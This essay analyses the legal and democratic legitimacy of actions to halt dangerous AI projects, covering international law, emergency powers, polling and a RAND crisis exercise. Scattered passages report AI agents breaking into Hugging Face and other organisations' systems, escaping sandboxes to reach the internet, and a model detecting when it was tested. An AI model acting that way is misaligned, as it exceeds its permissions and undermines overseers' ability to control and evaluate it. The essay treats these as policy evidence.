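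*Necessity in International Law* (Manton 2016) describes a state that pleads necessity as breaking an obligation it owes to a "less imperilled" state. This description fits misaligned superintelligence badly, because the superintelligence would endanger both states equally. The state that acted could argue that it was protecting the other state's essential interests too, but the other state would presumably disagree.

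A state can't plead necessity to excuse a bombing, because under the International Law Commission's articles the plea doesn't cover breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. Necessity might excuse a state for breaking a trade agreement to keep chips from another. But a state can't use the plea if it helped to cause the danger, which could be a problem for a government whose own companies had started the race to build superintelligence.

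The peril must also be imminent. In a 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's plea because the environmental dangers were too uncertain. A plea based on A's 20% estimate would probably fail for the same reason. MIRI, which thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, would have a better argument but would have to persuade the judges that its forecast was right.

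Most cyber sabotage does not amount to a use of force, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. Many lawyers think Stuxnet did, because it broke machines, but no state has officially said so. Some of the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes could count as force. Corrupting a model's data probably would not, but wrecking a data centre's power supply might.

Sabotage below that level can still be illegal. States may not coerce each other over matters each is free to decide, and B's research policy is such a matter until B signs a treaty. Sabotage meant to make B abandon its programme would probably break this rule. Secretly slowing the training run is harder to classify, because B might not know that anyone was pressuring it. France thinks that hacking into another country's systems can violate its sovereignty even without coercion. Britain has said since 2018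 that there is no such separate rule for cyberspace.

A state harmed by another state's breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state comply. B has committed no obvious breach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because human-rights law protects people from arbitrary loss of life. If courts accepted this, B might be in breach for allowing a reckless project. But human-rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so A could have trouble relying on them.

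The legal position would change if B had agreed to limit its training runs, or if its AI had already escaped.

| Legal basis for action by A | B breaks no rule and nobody is harmed | B breaks a limit it agreed to | B's AI escapes and damages other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed self-defence | No, on most views | No, on most views | Disputed |
| Countermeasures without force | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if B failed in a duty to prevent the harm |
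| Necessity, without force | Doubtful | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Security Council authorisation | Yes, if nobody vetoes it | Yes, if nobody vetoes it | Yes, if nobody vetoes it |

It is disputed whether a country could claim self-defence against an AI that no government controlled. The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop it. Many governments reject that claim, and no country has yet used it to justify force against an AI.

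### The Security Council

The Security Council can act much earlier than any single country. Article 39 of the Charter lets it respond to a "threat to the peace", a phrase it has interpreted broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, so it could probably do the same for a training run. It could then call on B to suspend the run, order other countries to stop trading with B, and authorise force if milder measures were inadequate.

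The UN Security Council can authorize sanctions or force only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members vetoes. A country involved in a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence, could therefore veto any such action against themselves. Permanent members might also protect a country that has no veto. If each of the five independently had an 80% chance of letting a resolution through, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

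The General Assembly can recommend action when the Security Council is deadlocked, but it cannot order any. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that explicitly provides for military action, which the paper says similar agreements often leave implicit. But a treaty can't bind countries that haven't joined it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

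### What a government may do at home

A legislature can ban a dangerous project in its own country. Governments that can't wait for a new law have emergency powers, but these vary widely. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare and are happening or about to happen. In such an emergency, ministers can make regulations that let officials confiscate or destroy property. The regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones.

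American emergency laws are less suited to stopping AI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', but Congress wrote it mainly to increase production, not halt it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only threats that come largely from abroad. The president also can't rely on the emergency alone for authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

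The American government has already taken a frontier model out of use by sending a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The letter did not detail the security concern, which Anthropic believed was a way to bypass one model's safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* reports that the government withdrew the order and access returned on 1 July.

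The order's legal basis is uncertain. According to Just Security, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving people access to a model counts as an "export" under the rules. The order also concerned finished models, so it is a weak precedent for stopping American staff from training a new one.

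Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* says the order explicitly prohibits mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports narrower wording, that nothing in the order authorises licensing. That wording would leave powers under other laws intact, which may be why the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic so soon after. A further order on "super intelligence" followed on 29 September, with a voluntary industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for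 working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission clearer powers. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so it might never apply to a company that kept a superintelligence inside its own laboratory in California.

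California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

Congress is considering stronger powers but had passed none by the beginning of December 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other. The development pause in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to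 The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| Power | In force in early December 2026 | Could it stop release or use? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Generally not |
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, for foreign nationals | Doubtful |
| California's and New York's laws | California's only | No general power | No general power |
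| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, after certain incidents | Not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Yes | Yes |

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act shows how a law can miss the most dangerous case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down, with fines of $20 million a day for not complying. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also wouldn't cover a developer's most powerful model if the developer only used it internally.

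### Why a developer has no comparable authority

A developer that disabled a rival's computers would be committing a crime in most countries. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes deliberate, unauthorised damage to computers with up to ten years in prison for a first offence. It exempts the lawfully authorised work of police and intelligence agencies but makes no exception for companies with good motives. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. A company that ordered an attack couldn't claim it was unintended, as developers could when their models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026.

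Companies generally can't legally hack an attacker, even in response to an attack. Members of Congress have proposed letting victims enter an attacker's network, but Congress has never passed such a law. Even if it did, the law would not let a company hack a rival to stop it from training a model, because training a model isn't an attack.

Property law makes some allowance for emergencies. A ship's crew may tie up at a stranger's dock in a storm, though the ship's owner must pay for any damage to the dock. But the necessity defence usually requires an immediate danger and no lawful alternative. American courts have repeatedly refused it to protesters who broke into nuclear weapons sites to prevent a future war. A developer that acted against a rival because it feared the rival's next model would face a similar difficulty.

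A government could ask a company to carry out sabotage abroad, but under international law the sabotage would count as the government's own act. If the company acted alone, the target might still blame the company's government.

Arguments for state action do not justify violence by private individuals. A state's claim to use force depends on laws that apply to everyone, officials who must answer for their decisions, and courts that can review those decisions. Someone who attacks a researcher or burns down an office acts without any of these, however sincerely they fear extinction. They would also achieve very little, since other people would carry on the work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to enforce a worldwide ban, reject violence by individuals.

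### What a developer may lawfully do

A developer is free to stop its own work, although it may have to answer to investors and to customers with contracts. But rival companies that agree to halt a product may break competition law, even if their motive is safety. They can, however, jointly ask the government to impose the same halt on all of them.

A developer can also give officials evidence of danger, as long as it respects other companies' secrets and the rules on classified information. Its employees may know more than its executives are willing to disclose. California's law protects some employees who speak up, but Broadband Breakfast reports that a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has not got past its first committee.

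Finally, a developer can petition governments, which, unlike sabotage, leaves the decision to people with the authority to make it. In June 2026 OpenAI called for binding national safety rules and compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the company had both safety and business reasons, since such rules would favour large, well-funded developers. The proposal could still be good, but the business motive is a reason for lawmakers to check the details.

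### Illegal but legitimate

An action can break the law and still seem justified. In 1999, despite opposition from Russia and China, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It found the bombing illegal because the UN Security Council had not authorised it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

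Critics object that this verdict lets powerful states break the law whenever they approve of their own reasons. Russia cited Kosovo as a precedent when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Others dispute the verdict on the facts, since most of the expulsions happened after the bombing began. Some of NATO's defenders also reject it, arguing that the campaign was legal.

The Commission used "legitimate" to mean roughly that the campaign was morally and politically justified. Defenders of a strike on an AI project would have to show that the strike was justified in this sense and, separately, that those who launched it had the authority to decide for others.

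Country A would find even the moral case harder to make than NATO did in Kosovo, where journalists and refugees could describe what was happening before the bombing started. Country A would have only a forecast, probably based partly on secret intelligence, and if the strike succeeded, nobody could ever check whether the forecast had been right. It could strengthen its case by publishing its evidence and taking it to the Security Council before striking, even if it expected a veto. It would lose the advantage of surprise, but other governments could judge whether the danger was real.

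An act can also be legal but illegitimate. If a president used a valid emergency law to shut down a developer for criticising him, on the pretext of safety, a court might find that he had stayed within his powers. He would still have had no right to use them to punish a critic.

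## Public consent before and after the fact

The campaign to ban superintelligence makes public agreement a formal condition for ending a ban, but not for imposing one. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It had at least 71,390 signatures by late July 2026, including 5,000 gathered by the campaign group Ekō.

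The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. But petition signatories are self-selected, and the 71,390 people who signed are fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's population.

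The statement's wording requires public support for building a superintelligence but not for banning one. That is reasonable for a ban, which a government can lift, but it is a poor justification for bombing a data centre to enforce the ban.

### What public buy-in could mean

The statement does not define strong public buy-in or specify which public it means. The most demanding interpretation is consent beforehand, where people hear about a plan, debate it and agree to it, perhaps in a referendum. Authorisation through elected bodies requires less of each citizen, because representatives make the decision. Acceptance afterwards means that people who were not consulted come to approve of what was done. The weakest interpretation is that nobody resists.

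Lack of resistance is poor evidence of consent. People can't resist secret sabotage they don't know about, and they may give in to what they think they can't prevent. In a survey described below, 67% of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, but only 16% were content for companies to do so under current conditions. AI developers therefore can't claim public consent on the grounds that few people have tried to stop them. But the lack of public consent to their work doesn't mean the public consents to someone stopping them by force.

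Public acceptance afterwards is worth more, since people at least know what they are accepting. But it comes too late to authorise the decision, and whoever acted may control much of the evidence people use to judge the action.

### What surveys show

Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. The most detailed survey on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its pollster, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 American adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), highlights that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure includes the 30% of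 respondents who chose "never".

News organisations and a university asked simpler questions a year later. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey run with the polling company YouGov, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *86% of Americans Support Independent Safety Standards for AI Companies*, on the Arabic-language news site El Balad, reports the results of a Quinnipiac University poll.

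| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Same survey | Same | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Same survey | Same | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% in favour |
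| CBS News and YouGov, 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 American adults | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| Associated Press and NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | American adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University, autumn 2026 | Americans | What to do about powerful AI while its safety is assessed | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |

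The figure 64% appears in the table for three different questions. Thinking that AI is developing too fast is a much weaker opinion than wanting a prohibition. Hardin also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the survey, 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes people who were unsure or were happy for companies to proceed through normal business processes.

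Support for a pause depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The Future of Life Institute let respondents support several policies at once, and 64% supported an immediate pause. Quinnipiac had respondents choose one option, with a slowdown among the alternatives, and only 30% chose a pause. In the institute's survey, 73% also supported slow, regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both policies. One policy could follow the other, but many respondents were probably expressing general worry with no particular law in mind.

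The institute's respondents also read a description of superhuman AI before answering, which mentioned its benefits and risks and many researchers' view that AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. This made their answers better informed than most people's would be, but also less typical. Of the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest.

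*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, but 81% said safety should come before staying ahead. A halt that also bound China would probably be more acceptable to these respondents than one that bound only American companies.

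None of the reported results from these surveys concerns sanctions, sabotage or military force, and people who support a goal may not support those means. If half of the people who favour a pause also favoured sanctions against a country that refused to join it, and an eighth favoured air strikes, 32% of the public would support sanctions and 8% would support air strikes. Those fractions are invented, and the real ones could be higher, particularly after a frightening incident. But a government that cited the existing polls as support for an attack would be attributing to its citizens a view they had not expressed.

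The surveys also cover only adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, although Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and says that his organisation has. What these adults think matters a great deal for what Congress does, but they can't consent to a strike on behalf of the people who live near its target.

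### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three kinds. Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from a fair, open and accountable procedure. A sudden action can have all three if it follows rules that people agreed on earlier, but a secret action usually has much less legitimacy.

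| Type of action | Participation | Fair procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that a legislature debates and passes | Yes | Yes | If it works |
| Sudden action under a law passed earlier | Yes, through the earlier vote | Yes, if officials keep to the law | If it works |
| Secret action by an elected government | Weak, since voters chose the government but not the policy | Partial, if judges or legislators approve it in private | If it works and people find out |
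| Secret action by a developer | None | None | If it works and people find out |

A developer acting in secret could hope to gain legitimacy only from the results, which are a weak basis for preventive action. Nobody knows the results when making the decision, and even afterwards a success would be hard to recognise. Suppose there was a 20% chance of catastrophe and the action removed it completely. In four cases out of five there would have been no catastrophe anyway, and in all five people would see a wrecked data centre and no catastrophe, so they couldn't tell whether the action had prevented one.

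Even good results would not show that the developer had the right to decide. Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy, in which authority is justified by its results, fits institutions such as central banks better. They operate for decades within a mandate from elected politicians, who can judge their record and change the mandate. The public would have no such opportunity with a single irreversible act.

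### Secrecy and consent

Open debate about a drastic action gives its target time to prepare. If a legislature spent months discussing whether to sabotage a foreign AI project, the project's owners could move their chips, copy their models and work faster. The debate might also end too late to avert the danger, since the leading developers' closest competitors are only about six months behind.

Secrecy avoids this but removes consent, and people who discover that they were deceived may undo what was done. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Although a secret court had approved the programme and some members of Congress knew about it, many Americans were outraged when Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

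How much prior public consent matters depends on how long the action has to last. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secret action has a 70% chance of stopping a rival project, and that open debate would halve this to 35% by warning the rival. A halt that began in secret then has an 80% chance of surviving each year of public anger, while one that people agreed to has a 95% chance of surviving each year.

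| How long the halt must last | Chance of success if it begins in secret | Chance of success if people agree to it first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 33% |
| 4 years | 29% | 29% |
| 10 years | 8% | 21% |

In this example, secrecy works better for delays shorter than about four years, and consent works better for longer ones. The exact threshold means little, but the pattern should hold whenever secrecy gives a one-time benefit and public anger does damage every year. This weakens the case for acting secretly, because solving alignment may take decades and a lasting halt would intrude further into people's work as algorithms improved. Someone who expected a catastrophe next month would still have a reason to prefer secrecy.

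The conflict between secrecy and public consent is also narrower than it first appears. Secrecy helps mainly against people who would resist. Two governments don't need to surprise each other if both want to stop developing superintelligence and each can check that the other has stopped. And a government can keep the details of an operation secret without hiding the policy, as when police carry out an unannounced raid under a law that legislators debated publicly.

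### Agreeing on the rules in advance

One defender of pivotal acts in the online debates compares them to fighting a fire. When a building is burning, people put the fire out without a vote and ask for everyone's opinion later. The defender adds that involving governments does not mean putting every measure to a vote of people who know little about the subject. The defender limits the argument to preventing something that would soon kill everyone.

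Elected governments make thousands of decisions without a referendum, and few people think those decisions lack authority. But the comparison with a fire brigade works better for governments than for AI developers. A fire brigade can break down a door because a public law, passed long before the fire, gives it that power. People also generally agree about whether a building is on fire, whereas they disagree about whether an AI project is about to kill everyone. A private group that broke into a house because it had calculated that a fire would start there next year would get little sympathy.

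A legislature could decide openly, in advance, what would trigger emergency action against an AI project, who could order it, which methods they could use and when the power would lapse. Officials could then act within hours, on authority the public had already given through its representatives. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that without such groundwork, coordination will either fail or happen "via much worse mechanisms".

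*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers rules that would stop a company from making a model more powerful once it showed a dangerous ability. The hardest part is choosing which abilities should trigger the rules. Some lines are fairly clear, such as whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, but others are vague. At present each company sets its own lines, tests its own models and can change the lines whenever it likes. An independent body would have to set the lines and run the tests instead.

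Even an independent body might not be able to tell whether a model was safe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. 80,000 Hours says that a trigger based on dangerous abilities may come too late, because by then the model exists and someone could steal it. A limit on computing power would take effect earlier, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

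Anyone who wants public consent must therefore choose between a precise rule and a vague one. Citizens and foreign governments can easily understand a limit on chips or calculations, and inspectors can check it, but it will sometimes stop harmless projects. A rule that mentioned only "imminent danger" would fit the threat better, but officials would decide what it meant in each case, so the public would have agreed to very little in particular. More drastic methods should have more precise triggers, so a vague rule might be good enough for ordering an inspection but not for launching a missile.

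Publishing a trigger also shows rivals what to hide. This is a real drawback, but if knowing the limit leads rivals to stay below it, the rule has served its purpose. One country's rules can't provide the consent of people in another country. That would take a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends preparing measures for negotiation before world leaders become alarmed, so that countries can adopt them quickly.

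Many people inside the industry want governments to prepare too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The letter came out on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures and had 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

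The letter signed by 1,324 tech employees asks for a way to slow AI development but leaves the decision to use it for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, which is probably why so many senior people could sign it. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to slow AI development. The letter is good evidence that insiders take the danger seriously, but the employees can't consent for the public any more than their companies can. Its main value for public consent is that its proposal would let people develop and debate the means of slowing AI openly, before anyone needed to use them.

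### How support changed during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic offers the best recent evidence on how people respond to sudden restrictions. On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home. A YouGov poll the next day found that 93% supported the measures. The House of Commons did not vote on the lockdown rules until May, so both public acceptance and parliamentary approval came after the lockdown began. In January 2021, when Johnson announced a third national lockdown, YouGov still found 85% in favour.

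In 2013, 60% of Swiss voters approved a new epidemics law that let the national government order whatever measures an "extraordinary situation" required. The government declared such a situation in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and closed shops and restaurants. Parliament passed a separate COVID-19 law that September. Opponents forced three referendums on that law and its amendments. The measures passed each time, with 60% in favour in June 2021 and 62% in both November 2021 and June 2023.

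The Swiss case is encouraging for advance rules, although voters in 2013 approved a very general power and few of them can have imagined a national lockdown. The later votes let voters judge how politicians had used emergency powers and gave opponents a lawful way to challenge that use. But the 2020 law also funded aid to businesses and workers, which made it easier to support.

People did not always follow policies that had high support. Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020, and found that people gradually reported less physical distancing but more mask-wearing, which was easier. Trust could also fall quickly. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time, found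 that confidence in the government fell sharply in England.

Restrictions on AI might in one respect keep public support more easily than pandemic lockdowns, since a limit on training new models would disrupt most people's daily lives very little, especially if they could keep using existing ones. Lockdowns kept people from their families and jobs, and most accepted them anyway. But the danger from the virus was visible, as hospitals filled up and governments published daily death counts. People asked to support a halt in AI would mostly have forecasts, which might seem less convincing the longer nothing went wrong.

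Lockdowns were also sudden, but people knew what their government was doing and why, and they could protest, sue or vote against it. The pandemic therefore suggests that the public may accept an open emergency measure without being asked first. It provides little evidence about how people would react to discovering a covert one, and none about attacks on other countries.

Approval in hindsight may be especially unreliable. Philipp Sprengholz and colleagues asked people in several countries to recall how dangerous they had thought COVID-19 was earlier in the pandemic, and compared the answers with what they had said at the time. People's memories were biased toward their later views. Vaccinated people tended to exaggerate their earlier worry, and unvaccinated people tended to play it down. If people remembered a drastic action against AI in the same way, their verdict years later would depend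 partly on which side they had since taken.

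## Who could decide in time, and who would restrain them afterwards

A decision to stop a dangerous AI goes through six stages. Someone has to detect the danger, work out who or what is behind it, authorise a response and carry it out. Later, someone has to review the decision and make those who acted give up their emergency powers. If each stage independently had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time. Governments are likely to fail at the early stages because they know too little, and developers at the late ones because nobody can hold them accountable.

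### Detecting the danger

The American government mostly learns about dangerous AI when a developer chooses to tell it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have reporting laws. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell regulators and sets no deadlines for doing so.

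The government could look for dangers itself, but the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has only $15 million a year. That is about $250,000 for each of the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, and it tests American models too. China's government has more power over its companies and has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But several agencies share the work, and Lee and Hedlin note that China has no central body specialising in AI safety.

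In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force will review how the government hears about AI-related hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing laws. It has 120 days to report, until around the beginning of February 2027. So in December 2026 the United States had a body studying AI emergencies, but that body had no regulatory power to deal with one.

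Clayton said that Trump had insisted on keeping the United States ahead, and that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). That instruction may also make him reluctant to recommend halting an American project and more likely to see danger in a Chinese one.

### Finding the culprit

RAND designed its Robot Insurgency exercise, published in October 2025, to find out what officials would need in an AI emergency. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times from spring 2025. Each two-hour session had two turns and 11 to 14 players.

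In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

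The players' response depended on whom they suspected. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and respond forcefully, to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

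A wrong guess could therefore be disastrous. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that an AI has escaped. If the committee acts at once against China, it has a 40% chance of confronting a country whose help it needs. If it waits a week for better evidence while the number of infected machines doubles every two days, it will face about 11 times as many infected machines.

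Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These steps postpone the dilemma but don't remove the attacker. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

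The players had even more trouble working out how to carry out a decision. In every run, they wanted to shut down infected systems and attack the rogue AI, but they did not know which systems they could switch off separately, and private companies owned many of them. One group realised that the AI might have compromised the networks they needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Vermeer was similarly pessimistic in his review of last resorts, but he also co-wrote the exercise report, so the two findings are not fully independent.

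Four runs are too few to show what a real committee would do. Even if only half of all such groups would support an idea, four groups in a row would support it about 6% of the time. About two thirds of the roughly 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only seven were current or former principals. The players also had no preparation, and in the second turn RAND told them that an AI was definitely responsible, which real officials might never learn.

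The exercise also began after the harm had started, so its players never had to decide whether to attack a project that had hurt nobody. MAIM and most pivotal acts would require that decision, and officials would probably find it harder to agree on.

### Warning the other side

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China in place before a crisis. The two governments have since agreed to create one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their September statements, which announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and promised another exchange by November.

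On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. No public report seems to have confirmed by early December that the channel was working or that the promised exchange had taken place.

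Trump and President Xi discussed AI in person later in November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. If the two leaders keep to the agreement, they might be unable to leave it to another AI to fight a fast-spreading one, even if people could not react quickly enough.

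Even with a working channel, each government could share only what it knew and was willing to reveal. Lee and Hedlin argue that the companies do not yet give either government the information it would need to send. The government that received a warning would also have to believe it. If American software attacked Chinese power stations and Washington said an AI had escaped, Beijing would have to consider whether this was an excuse. Earlier exchanges about smaller incidents could help, because each side would learn whether the other's reports were accurate.

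### When developers stopped themselves

A developer usually learns about problems with its models before any government does, and it can stop its own training within hours. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Background | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
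| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Its models broke into three organisations' systems | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The start of training for its next model | Concerns about security and alignment | At least six weeks |

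Each company decided by itself when to stop and restart, and its decision bound nobody else. Three of the four pauses came after a model had already escaped or broken in somewhere. This is good evidence that developers will stop for a while after an accident, but weak evidence that they would stop because of a forecast. The companies also gave up little by pausing. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, about 6% of a six-month lead, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year while competitors caught up.

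The September pause was still useful. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It described the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, so the public could not judge them until three weeks after training resumed.

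### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a much firmer commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's 2023 policy required it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

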